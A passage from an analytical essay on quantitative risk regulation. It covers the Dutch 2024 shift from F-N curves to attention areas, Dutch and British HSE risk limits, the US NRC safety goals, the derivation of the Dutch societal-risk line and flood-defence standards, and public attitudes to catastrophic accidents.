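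The individual limit stayed almost the same. Article 5.7 sets a limit value, which municipalities must observe, of 1 in 1,000,000 a year for location-based risk at vulnerable buildings, such as homes, and very vulnerable buildings, such as hospitals and primary schools. For less vulnerable buildings, such as small offices, article 5.11 sets the same figure as a "standard value", which a municipality may depart from in a particular case if it gives reasons.

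Even the limit value has exceptions. A municipality may allow a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 for vulnerable buildings for at most three years, if the site will meet the ordinary limit afterwards. This exception does not apply to very vulnerable buildings. The limit does not cover vulnerable buildings that belong functionally to a hazardous activity, or those beside certain tunnels and inland waterways.

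A municipality can also group hazardous businesses in a designated risk area. The 10⁻⁶ limit then applies at the edge of the area instead of at each building inside it. The municipality may not allow very vulnerable buildings in the area, and it may allow other new buildings only if it considers them necessary for the area or its businesses. It has no duty to take societal risk into account within the area. The decree's section on airports is empty and marked "reserved".

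### Attention areas in place of the F-N curve

Societal risk changed much more. Under the old rules, authorities calculated an F-N curve for the people within reach of a site and compared it with the reference value. Since 2024 the law has instead defined three kinds of "attention area" around a hazardous activity. Each marks where an accident could still endanger the lives of people inside buildings:

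- The fire area extends to the distance at which heat from burning liquid or a jet of burning gas has fallen to 10 kilowatts per square metre, about ten times the strength of full sunlight.
- The explosion area extends to the distance at which a blast wave has fallen to 10 kilopascals, about a tenth of normal air pressure. If the danger is a tank of liquefied gas that bursts and burns as a fireball, the boundary is a heat level of 35 kilowatts per square metre.
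- The toxic-cloud area extends as far as the gas could kill people indoors. For decisions on new building, the law cuts it off at 1.5 km.

NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet for the fire services, warns that people outdoors may be in danger even beyond these boundaries because no building shields them. In 2018 a working group of fire, health and environmental services wrote a manual for such cases, but it has no legal force.

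Inside an attention area, article 5.15 of the Bkl requires the municipality to take account of the yearly chance that an accident kills a group of ten or more people. The article sets no maximum for that chance, and a municipality can comply without anyone calculating it. It complies if its plan allows no vulnerable buildings or places in the area, or if the plan allows them but the municipality ensures that there are measures to protect the people there, that few people are present, or that they stay only briefly.

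The boundaries are defined by an accident's effects, not by its frequency or the number of people nearby. If an explosion would kill everyone within its attention area and has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, a site with 100 people in the area is exactly at the old reference value. With 1,000 people, the site exceeds the value a hundredfold, and if the explosion is also ten times more frequent, a thousandfold. The attention area is the same in all three cases, and article 5.15 has no threshold to separate them. A conscientious municipality would still treat them differently, but it would have to choose its own standard.

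The law also says that a municipality must, in principle, designate fire and explosion areas as zones where new buildings need extra protection. The municipality may shrink such a zone or choose not to designate one, except where it allows very vulnerable buildings.

The duty in article 5.15 also does not apply to buildings and activities that were already lawful when the article took effect. A neighbourhood built around a chemical plant before 2024 can therefore stay as it is without a new assessment.

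### The government's reasons

The government explained the change in the notes to a draft decree, Ministerie van IenW's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026). It argued that the old system presented safety as "an abstract curve" produced by a complex calculation. Attention areas were meant to make the decision less technical for local politicians and to get safety considered earlier, while planners could still move a building or change its use. If a municipality considers safety only at the end, some measures are no longer possible and others delay the project.

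The ministry also argues that the calculation leaves out measures that might save lives. A developer can turn a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, and a municipality can provide good access roads for the emergency services. Some measures of this kind cost nothing extra. But they did not change the calculated societal risk, so planners who looked only at the curve had little reason to take them.

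That is a real weakness of F-N calculations, but not a reason to abandon them. A municipality could plan escape routes and also calculate how many people could die in a single accident, and how often. Without that calculation, it could miss that the possible death toll is growing from one project to the next, as can happen under HSE's case-by-case planning advice in Britain. Cost is unlikely to have been the main obstacle for large projects, since the ministry estimates that a risk calculation for the activities in its draft costs €3,000 to €7,000.

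### Where calculations remain

The reform kept quantitative risk assessment. According to NIPV, a company applying for a permit for a hazardous activity must describe possible accidents and calculate the distances to the 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ contours. It must also calculate the attention areas, including the full extent of a toxic cloud that reaches beyond 1.5 km. The permitting authority has to take account of accidents with ten or more deaths, as a municipality does in its plan. It may use the attention areas for this, ask the applicant to calculate the societal risk, or do the calculation itself. National regulations still prescribe the method, so an authority can still obtain an F-N curve.

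LPG filling stations, where the criterion line began, lost some national supervision. Under plans NIPV described in 2020, the permit requirement for LPG refuelling would move from national rules to the municipal plan. The regional emergency services would lose their automatic right to advise on these permits and would have to ask the municipality to include that right in its plan.

The old transport rules required authorities to consider societal risk within 200 metres of the main roads, railways and waterways for dangerous goods. Farther out, they had to consider whether people could save themselves and whether the emergency services could cope. This outer zone could extend several kilometres for toxic substances. Since 2024 these routes have had fixed-width attention areas for fire and explosion. The 2026 draft would add a 300-metre area for toxic clouds, far narrower than the old outer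 zone. Ministerie van IenW says this addition would complete the reform. Article 5.15 also covers building in the attention areas along these routes, and again it sets no F-N line.

### How provinces and municipalities have responded

The law leaves the method open, so local authorities have started to write their own rules, some of which still provide for calculating societal risk. One municipality's policy in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official journal for Dutch municipalities, defines "calculated" societal risk as the result of the methods that national regulations prescribe.

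Another municipality adopted an external-safety programme in March 2026, also published in the Gemeenteblad (2026). It explained that the national government no longer sets the rules for hazardous companies, pipelines and transport routes. This is a fair description of societal risk, but it overstates the overall change, because the 10⁻⁶ limit and the boundaries of the attention areas are still national. A month later, Stichtse Vecht, a municipality near Utrecht, published its own policy (Gemeente Stichtse Vecht (2026)), which counts wind turbines and airports as hazardous activities, along with chemical sites and transport.

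Some provinces had prepared before the Act took effect. One province's rules in the Provinciaal blad (2023) call for a quantitative account of societal risk for certain wind-turbine projects. One condition is that another hazardous installation stands within the distance a turbine could throw debris. The calculation must then include knock-on accidents, such as a broken blade hitting a gas tank. In some situations the province also aims to prevent any rise in societal risk. That test can be stricter than the old reference value for a low-risk site and looser for one that already exceeds that value. Another set of rules in the Provinciaal blad (2023) defines calculated societal risk in a similar way and names three software packages for calculating it.

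Two identical sites in neighbouring municipalities can now face different tests for large accidents, which may suit local circumstances. Authorities could also reach different decisions under the old system, but they had to justify them against the same number, which made the decisions easier to compare.

### The Dutch and British limits compared

For accidents with 50 or more deaths, the Dutch line allows a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in 2.5 million years. HSE's 2001 criterion allows 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 500 times as high. HSE's 2012 guidance extended that criterion into a line with a slope of 1. The Dutch line is steeper, so the ratio between the two limits grows with the number of deaths. On that line, the British limit for accidents with n or more deaths is 10n times the Dutch one.

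| Deaths, at least | Dutch line (10⁻³/n²) | HSE's upper line (10⁻²/n) | HSE's "broadly acceptable" line (10⁻⁴/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |

The Dutch line meets the boundary of HSE's broadly acceptable region at 10 deaths and is below it at every higher number, so on paper the Dutch rule out some risks that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The Dutch maximum individual risk for a home is 1 in a million a year, which is also the level below which HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is a hundred times higher.

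Yet *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) found that land use and levels of risk in the two countries were "very similar". Ale called this surprising and explained that both sets of criteria have to be understood in their historical, legal and political context. Criteria with the same numerical values can therefore mean different things.

The British and Dutch limits differ largely because the law uses them differently. The Dutch limit works more like a pass mark. Municipalities apply it directly when they decide whether houses may stand at a given place, so it has to be close to the level of safety that the government wants. HSE's upper limit can be much looser because the ALARP duty requires British operators to keep reducing a risk well after they have met that limit.

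Dutch policy also has a principle that risks should be as low as reasonably achievable. Jongejan reports that people often interpret it as a call for continuous reduction.

For land use, the Dutch limit should be compared with the thresholds in HSE's advice on new housing, which are 1 and 10 in a million a year, rather than with HSE's upper limit. The lower threshold equals the Dutch limit, though HSE calculates the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, not the risk of death. Between the two thresholds, HSE may accept some housing that Dutch law would forbid, but the difference is much less than a factor of 100.

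The factor of 500 for large accidents probably also mattered less than it seems, because neither country enforced its figure strictly. Dutch authorities could exceed the reference value if they justified it, and the British government never settled how to use societal risk in planning. Ale compared the two countries in 2005, long before the Dutch reform, so his comparison doesn't show whether the outcomes are still alike. But the methods have become more similar. Dutch municipalities considering flats near a chemical plant now look at the type of building, the number of people inside and how well they are protected. HSE has long based its advice on the first two.

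## The case for a limit on each person's risk

The British and Dutch limits on individual risk differ by a factor of a hundred, but both rest on the idea that nobody should have to live with more than a certain level of danger for other people's gain. A town may want the jobs and taxes that a chemical plant brings, but the family next door still has a claim to a minimum of safety.

HSE calls this kind of rule an equity-based criterion. Its premise is that all individuals have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". In practice, the regulator usually sets a maximum risk for each person. If no measure can bring a person's risk below that maximum, the activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits.

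HSE contrasts this criterion with two others, and its own framework draws on all three. Under a utility-based criterion, the regulator compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it would prevent, and may give extra weight to safety. Under a technology-based criterion, operators must use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE objects that this would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

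A purely utility-based criterion puts no upper bound on anyone's risk. Suppose one person lives beside a plant and has a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for the public. Removing that risk for 25 years would prevent 0.025 expected deaths, worth £25,000 at £1 million per death. Even if the operator had to spend up to ten times the benefit, it could refuse any measure that cost more than £250,000. If 100 people lived there at the same risk, it would have to spend up to £25 million. A person's protection under cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on how many neighbours they have, unlike their protection under an equity-based limit.

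### Why an average will not do

HSE's figures for gas accidents show why the limit has to apply to individuals. The national average risk was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, but the tenants of negligent landlords faced a higher risk. HSE gives no figure for these tenants. If half of the deaths fell on one person in 300, each of those people would have a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for the public, while the national average would stay the same.

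Although the average risk was low, HSE took enforcement action where appropriate and publicised the need for annual checks on gas appliances. It explained that "societal concerns" had in effect overridden the averaged figures. A simpler explanation is that the average was the wrong figure to use, because a homeowner's well-maintained boiler lowers the average without reducing the risk to a tenant with a faulty one.

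### The argument from rights

The rights-based argument depends on how gains and losses are divided among separate people. Suppose a power plant saves a million households £10 a year each and exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 100 yearly chance of death. At £1 million per death, a cost-benefit analyst would value the neighbour's risk at £10,000 a year, far less than the total savings of £10 million. But each household gains only £10. The best justification the owner could offer the neighbour is that many other people each save a little money. On the rights-based view, that is not good enough, however many households there are.

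Consent also matters, because a climber chooses a dangerous sport and enjoys it, whereas someone living near a plant may have had no say in the risk and may gain nothing from it. Ash's *Energy Supply, Risk and Justice*, a Cambridge working paper on energy regulation, cites research from 1969 which found that the public tolerates imposed risks only at about a thousandth of the level it tolerates for voluntary ones. A finding about attitudes cannot establish a right, but it suggests that many people draw this distinction.

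Ash also gives a political reason for fairness. People are more willing to leave safety to officials if they believe the system treats them much as it treats others. If they lose that trust, they may try to protect themselves, for instance by obstructing a plant's operations. However, a maximum only partly achieves the fair distribution of risks that Ash argues for. Under a limit of 1 in a million, one street could be just below the limit while the next has almost no risk.

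A right to be free of every imposed risk would forbid almost everything, including driving past someone's house. The right must therefore be a right to a certain level of protection, and the argument for it does not determine that level. Regulators have mostly based the level on risks that people already run. HSE compares its figure of 1 in a million a year with an average background risk of death, over a lifetime, of about 1 in 100 a year, which is ten thousand times as high.

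The argument is weaker when the benefit to other people is also safety. HSE estimates that electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but electricity also lights and heats homes and runs life-support machines, and HSE thinks it saves many more lives than it takes. If closing a plant would cause deaths elsewhere, the people who would die have the same kind of claim as the neighbour. A limit that holds "whatever the benefits" is then much harder to defend.

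### A utilitarian argument for the same limit

Utilitarians judge a policy by the total welfare it produces, so they might be expected to reject individual limits. Jongejan shows that they need not. Let gᵢ be person i's exposure, such as a yearly probability of death, and let Uᵢ(gᵢ) be how bad that exposure is for them. The total to be minimised is then

Σᵢ Uᵢ(gᵢ)

If people mind a risk in proportion to its size, only the total exposure matters. But if they mind large risks more than proportionately, the few people with very high exposures could account for most of the total welfare loss, and capping those exposures would raise total welfare.

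The imaginary sites A (100 people, each with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴) and C (10,000 people, each with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶) have the same expected deaths. If the harm to each person rises with the square of the risk, the total harm is 100 × (10⁻⁴)², or 10⁻⁶, at site A and 10,000 × (10⁻⁶)², or 10⁻⁸, at site C. On that assumption, concentrating the risk on fewer people makes the total harm a hundred times greater.

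Jongejan's argument also assumes that the people affected cannot settle the matter by bargaining. In Jongejan's example, which uses characters from *The Simpsons*, Homer lives beside Mr Burns's power plant and values the risk to his house at $100. Converting the house into a bunker for $5 would reduce that to $40, as would a $25 safety device at the plant. If Burns had to compensate Homer for the risk, he would pay him to build the bunker, and both could be better off. In a real town, such bargains tend to fail because there are many residents, the risk is hard to observe, and anyone who might receive compensation has a reason to exaggerate. A legal limit protects residents who cannot negotiate for themselves.

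The conclusion depends on how people feel about high exposures, which Jongejan does not measure. The argument also supports something weaker than an unconditional right. If people's dislike of risk rises smoothly with exposure, a regulator should spend more on protecting the most exposed people, but further exposure doesn't become unacceptable at any particular point. A strict limit would then be a convenient approximation, and a consistent utilitarian would have to let it be broken if others stood to gain enough.

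The two arguments also differ on whether the neighbour could sell their protection. A utilitarian would not object if the neighbour freely accepted money for bearing more risk, but someone who regards the protection as a basic right might. According to American studies that Jongejan cites, compensation can reduce opposition to unwanted facilities in general. For nuclear waste stores it can increase opposition, because residents may see the money as a bribe.

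### Whether the limit makes a difference

Jongejan reports, but does not resolve, a dispute over whether the Dutch limit is of much use. Some people say nobody would exceed it anyway, because industry standards and rules that protect workers already make accidents so unlikely that a bystander's chance of being killed is extremely low. Others reply that individual risks would rise sharply if the limit were removed.

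The answer probably depends on how strict the limit is. HSE has acknowledged that its limits, which are much looser than the Dutch limit for the public, rarely affect a decision. In the Netherlands, the government had to provide a special budget for the bottlenecks that the new risk criteria created. Some existing sites and their surroundings evidently did not meet the criteria, despite all the other safety rules.

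Jongejan notes that the individual limit had another use, however this dispute is settled. Unlike the societal-risk criteria, it was legally binding and easy to show on a map, and by keeping homes away from a site it crudely limited the number of people an accident could reach.

### The problem of worst cases

HSE reports a different objection, that equity-based criteria often lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. Regulators then systematically overestimate risks, which alarms the public and makes industry pay for precautions that achieve little.

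A limit that protects everyone has to protect the most exposed person, so the analyst looks for that person or assumes a hypothetical one. The Dutch calculation assumes someone who is always present and has no protection. A real resident who is at home two-thirds of the time, behind walls that halve the chance of death, has only a third of the calculated risk. If the analyst also makes pessimistic assumptions about leaks and weather, the overestimates multiply.

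This is a good reason to choose the hypothetical person carefully, but not to give up the limit. A regulator could assume ordinary habits and an ordinary house at the most exposed address. Or it could keep the pessimistic assumptions and set a looser limit to compensate. The objection matters less in Britain, where few activities come close to the upper limit and a moderate overestimate seldom changes the result. It matters more in the Netherlands, where the calculated risk contour determines whether people can build a house.

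### When more people move in

Individual risk is calculated for a place, so it does not change when more people move there. Defenders of rights would approve, because they hold that one person's claim to protection should not depend on how many others share it. But a regulator who relies only on an individual limit has no reason to object as the exposed population grows.

Safety improvements can even encourage that growth. In 2005 the Dutch LPG industry agreed with the government to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker trucks, which made explosions less likely. The risk contours moved closer to the filling stations, and Jongejan points out that this gave some municipalities more land to build on. If 200 people moved onto such land, each with a risk just under 10⁻⁶ a year, they would add almost 2 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, though no one's risk would exceed the limit.

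Jongejan observes that new building often offsets plant owners' safety efforts in this way. It also gives owners less reason to make them. When homes come closer, residents notice more of the noise and smoke, so an owner who pays for extra safety may gain little from it.

### The American safety goals

The numerical objectives in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety policy concern individuals, but the agency measures their risk as an average over an area. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the policy to the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1980 the agency's advisory committee proposed limits on the risk to the most exposed individuals and separate limits on the total number of deaths. The final policy of 1986 has two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional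 risk to life and health" from nuclear power. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

Two numerical objectives indicate whether the goals have been met:

- For an average individual within one mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
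- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

NRC (2026), the agency's response to public comments on a new licensing rule, gives the objectives as yearly probabilities of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer. Both are close to the Dutch limit of 10⁻⁶.

The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective was an individual goal, because it did not depend on the number of people affected. The objective looks like a limit on societal risk because it refers to a population. A staff paper, NRC (1998), still described it as dealing with societal risk, but acknowledged that the staff calculated it for an average individual.

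Averaging over an area brings back the problem of the gas figures on a smaller scale, and the result depends heavily on the area chosen. A trial version of the policy in 1983 used a radius of 50 miles for cancer, which gives a circle with 25 times the area of the ten-mile circle in the final policy. If people lived at the same density throughout and all the risk fell within ten miles, the larger circle would cut the average risk by a factor of 25. NRC chose ten miles because most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that distance. It also closed a loophole for prompt deaths by requiring the analyst to assume that someone lives one mile from the boundary if nobody lives within that distance.

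Average risk can also fall when more people move in. Suppose 1,000 people near a plant each have a yearly cancer risk of 4 × 10⁻⁶, twice the objective. Then 3,000 people settle farther out, but still within ten miles, where the risk is 10⁻⁷. The average drops to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and the plant meets the objective, although the original residents are no safer and the expected number of deaths has risen. A limit on the most exposed person's risk could not be met this way.

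The objectives are not binding limits either. In 1986 the NRC wrote that they did not replace its regulations and should not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be a significant addition. The agency could have made the objectives binding in Part 53, its new optional set of licensing rules for reactors. An early draft included the numbers, but the NRC removed them on the grounds that the safety goals were meant to apply generically and not to individual plants.

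Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants must propose their own measure of a plant's overall risk and a target for it. In its response to comments, the NRC confirmed that the 1986 objectives are acceptable but that applicants may propose others. The agency declined one commenter's request to put the objectives in the rule so that human health would come before efficiency. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a critique by an advocacy group, predicts that most applicants will use established benchmarks anyway, to reduce the risk of rejection. That would make the 1986 objectives an unofficial standard, but it still would not guarantee any particular neighbour of a plant a limit on their risk.

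The NRC deals with the number of people near a reactor mainly through its rules on where reactors may be built. It has long preferred sparsely populated areas. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) dates to July 2026, would keep this preference but allow a reactor in a more densely populated area if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified it. The individual objectives could not provide that comparison, because they do not depend on how many people are affected.

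## The case for a separate limit on large accidents

An individual risk limit does not restrict how many people may die in a single accident. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, point out that many small accidents can pass largely unnoticed, whereas one with many deaths can shock a nation.

The expected number of deaths already includes the victims of large accidents, so the shock such accidents cause doesn't by itself justify a second limit. Supporters of an F-N limit have to show either that 100 deaths in one accident do more harm than 100 deaths in separate accidents, or that the people who decide how safe a plant should be would otherwise ignore part of the harm.

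### Harm beyond the victims

Jongejan argues that a bargain between a plant and its neighbours leaves out everyone else who cares about the neighbours' safety. Suppose Mr Burns and Homer have already agreed on a bunker for Homer's house. A further safety device at the plant would cost $25 but be worth only $10 to Homer, so neither man would pay for it. But if 1,000 other people in Springfield would each pay 2 cents to make Homer safer, the device is worth $30 and Burns ought to install it. Jongejan concludes that without societal-risk criteria, large accidents would probably be more frequent than society wants.

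This argument would justify extra protection for a single neighbour just as well as for a thousand. It supports a separate limit on large accidents only if outsiders suffer more from them than from small ones. Jongejan gives one reason to think they do: an accident at one LPG filling station would probably make people throughout the Netherlands worry about safety. Their anxiety is a real loss that neither the plant nor its neighbours would count. An F-N limit is one remedy, and Jongejan also mentions raising the compensation that courts award.

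An accident in one country can also reduce trust among people in another. In their review *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, the economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) cite a survey of people living near a nuclear plant in China. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the residents thought a nuclear accident was much more likely than they had before, and they were much less willing to accept the risk.

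Such reactions don't necessarily follow the death toll. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths can adequately represent an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of what may happen next. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time, yet it led to the American nuclear safety goals. An F-N curve would leave out that accident because it counts only deaths.

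A large accident can also damage a community's ability to function. A hundred deaths in one village might leave its school and fire station without enough staff, whereas the same number spread across a country would not. The American President and Vice President travel separately for a similar reason. Rheinberger and Treich cite an extreme case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares the certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million, about two-thirds of the American population. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases. Sunstein thinks the second risk is far worse, because losing most of a country would do much more than a million times the harm to society of losing 200 people.

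But deaths that happen together can do less harm to the survivors. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same whether or not they fly together, but if they do, there is almost no chance that some will be left to mourn the others.

The argument about emergency services is simpler. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 50 badly burned people at once and save half of them, while everyone left untreated dies. Ten separate accidents with 50 injured each would cause 250 deaths. One accident with 500 injured would cause 475. Jongejan therefore wants planners to decide how often demand may exceed the capacity of the emergency services.

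These extra deaths belong in the accident's death toll. If the analyst has already counted 475 deaths, a steeper criterion line would penalise the site for the overloaded hospitals a second time. The steeper line is a reasonable correction only when the calculation leaves out the overload. A fixed dose-response function leaves it out because it gives the same fraction of deaths however many people are hurt.

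Large losses are also harder to share. An insurer can cheaply carry many small, unrelated risks because they average out, but a flood hits thousands of policyholders at once. Jongejan lists this concentration among the main obstacles to insuring large floods in the Netherlands. Where people cannot buy full cover at a fair price, bearing a risk typically costs more than the expected loss, so a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the expected loss understates how much protection is justified. Dutch flood engineers applied a similar idea to deaths.

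### Deriving the Dutch line

Vrijling (1985), in *Some considerations of an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands*, a report for the government's technical advisory committee on flood defences, described two ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. One was economic. The other used accident statistics to infer what society apparently accepts already. TU Delft gives the committee's rule for the whole country as

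E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

N is the number of people that one type of activity kills nationwide in a year, E(N) is its expected value, and σ(N) is its standard deviation. The committee proposed a weight of k = 3 on σ(N). The policy factor β is higher for activities that people choose and benefit from. TU Delft sets it at 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for exposure to floods and 0.01 for living near a factory or LPG station.

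The standard deviation is what separates rare large accidents from frequent small ones. If an activity has a probability p of an accident that kills exactly n people, then

E = np and σ = n√(p(1 − p))

An activity that kills one person with a probability of 10⁻² a year has 0.01 expected deaths and a standard deviation of about 0.0995. One that kills 100 people with a probability of 10⁻⁴ also has 0.01 expected deaths, but its standard deviation is about 1. With k = 3, the left side of the rule is about 0.31 for the first activity and 3.01 for the second. (TU Delft's table prints 0.0099 as the first standard deviation, which is actually the variance, its square.)

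To get a limit for a single site, suppose there are N_A independent sites and that each has the same p and n. For small p, one site's standard deviation is close to n√p. The variances of independent sites add up, so the national figures are

E(N) = N_A·n·p and σ(N) ≈ n√(N_A·p)

If accidents are rare even nationwide, the term with σ is much larger than E(N), which can be dropped. The rule becomes

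k·n·√(N_A·p) ≤ 100β

and, after squaring and rearranging,

p ≤ (100β / (k√N_A))² / n²

With β = 0.03, k = 3 and N_A = 1,000, the constant is (3 / 94.9)², or 10⁻³, which gives the Dutch line for industrial sites, 10⁻³/n². Dropping E(N) makes little difference, since at 10 deaths and a probability of 10⁻⁵ for each site, E(N) is 0.1 and kσ(N) is 3.

For rare accidents, the slope of 2 follows from the committee's rule, although *Flood risk evaluation*, a set of engineering lecture notes, presents it as an assumption. The standard deviation grows with n√p, so if an accident kills ten times as many people, its probability must be a hundred times lower to keep the standard deviation the same. Changing k changes the height of the line but not its slope, and k = 1 would make the line nine times higher. If the committee had limited only expected deaths, the same figures would have given a limit of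 0.003/n, which has a slope of 1.

The derivation is a weaker justification than it looks. The β of 0.03 is three times the value that TU Delft lists for factories and LPG stations. With 0.01, the line would be nine times stricter than the one the government adopted. TU Delft takes the formula for single sites from a 1998 paper, published years after the government set its limit for filling stations. The β was probably chosen to reproduce the existing line, which would explain the close match.

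The formula also assumes that each site can have only one size of accident. A site whose F-N curve followed the Dutch line from 10 to 10,000 deaths would comply, but its standard deviation would be almost four times as large as the formula assumes. A thousand such sites would therefore reach almost four times the national budget.

It is doubtful that dike areas flood independently. In 1953 a single storm caused about 140 breaches in roughly ten of today's Dutch dike areas, according to Jonkman and colleagues. If 100 areas always flooded together, the national standard deviation would be ten times as high as if they flooded independently, and the line would have to be 100 times lower.

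A more basic problem is the use of accident statistics to decide what is acceptable. Jongejan notes that this treats what "is" as what "ought" to be, though the method can still help to identify unusual risks. It can also count a risk as accepted when someone has no alternative, such as a poor man who has to drive an old, unsafe car to work.

### Individual and societal limits for a dike

TU Delft applies both limits to a "dike ring", an area enclosed by flood defences and high ground. If the area floods, each person in it has a one-in-ten chance of dying. The individual limit for floods is 10⁻⁵ a year, so the probability of a flood can be at most 10⁻⁴ a year. For the societal limit, β = 0.1, k = 3 and about 100 dike rings give a constant of (10/30)², or 0.11. The probability of a flood that kills n people can therefore be at most 0.11/n².

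| People in the flooded area | Deaths in a flood | Individual limit on flood probability | Societal limit on flood probability | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | individual |
| 333 | 33 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | about equal |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | societal |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | societal |

The individual limit is stricter for floods that kill fewer than about 33 people, and the societal limit is stricter for larger ones. In a hamlet of 100 people, the societal limit alone would allow a flood about once in 900 years, which would put each resident's yearly risk at 11 times the individual limit. In a town of 10,000, the individual limit alone would allow a flood with 1,000 deaths once in 10,000 years, 900 times as often as the societal limit allows. A country with both small and large dike rings therefore needs both limits.

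TU Delft adds an economic criterion, under which the best flood probability is inversely proportional to the damage. Of the three criteria, it finds the individual limit strictest for areas where a flood would kill up to about 10 people, and the societal limit strictest for areas where the death toll would be large. The economic criterion is presumably strictest for areas in between.

The example's societal line would be very demanding if applied to real dikes. Jonkman and colleagues estimated that a flood in the South Holland dike ring has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 1,566 people on average. The line would allow a flood with that many deaths only about once in 22 million years. The limit is this strict partly because the example gives every dike ring the same share of the national budget, however many people live there.

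The Dutch flood standards that took effect in 2017 combined the three criteria more flexibly. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, another set of lecture notes, explains that the old standards specified the water levels and other loads that a dike had to withstand, while the new ones set a maximum probability that the defence fails. Engineers calculated the maximum probability that each criterion allowed, and the strictest result determined the standard. The government also considered interests that the calculations left out, such as the gas fields in the north and Schiphol airport.

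The government set the maximum individual risk at 10⁻⁵ a year for everyone behind the main flood defences. A state committee had proposed 10⁻⁶ in 2008, the same limit as for industrial sites, but Jonkman and colleagues questioned whether this was feasible. The lecture notes defend the looser limit on the grounds that flooding is a more natural hazard and that far more people are exposed to it.

The highest failure probability allowed for the flood defences is the individual limit divided by the chance that a person would fail to evacuate and then die in a flood. In a shallow polder (low-lying land behind dikes) where 90% of people could leave in time and 1% of the rest would die, the defences may fail once in 100 years. In a deep polder where nobody could leave and 10% would die, the defences may fail only once in 10,000 years.

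For the economic criterion, engineers compared the cost of stronger defences with the damage they would prevent, projected to 2050. Jongejan notes that cost-benefit analyses of Dutch flood defences had valued every death equally, with no extra weight for deaths in large floods.

Engineers applied the societal criterion nationally, drawing an F-N curve for floods in the whole country and comparing it with lines based on the committee's rule. The existing risk was above the levels the rule would usually accept. Standards based only on individual and economic risk would already bring the curve below the line for β = 1, the loosest value in the range usually proposed for floods. Planners then proposed stricter standards for six areas with relatively high societal risk. The societal criterion was therefore used mainly to adjust standards based largely on the other two criteria.

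The government expected the new standards to make a flood that kills more than 100 people 15 to 20 times less likely. Most of that improvement probably comes from the individual and economic criteria.

### Whether people mind one large accident more

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, severe ones. The usual argument for a slope of 2 relies on the public having this attitude. But when researchers have asked people to choose, most have preferred to prevent the small accidents.

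Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%, according to Rheinberger and Treich.

Jones-Lee and Loomes asked a similar question about the London Underground in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (1995). Of 222 people, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce large accidents.

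The same study found that people valued preventing a death on the Underground substantially more than preventing one on the road. This premium came entirely from control, voluntariness and responsibility, not from the possibility of a catastrophe. Responsibility also mattered in two later surveys on British rail safety. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) found that people put a higher value on preventing deaths caused by a failure of the railway than on preventing those caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour. These are reasons to protect people from imposed risks, but they apply equally to accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill a hundred.

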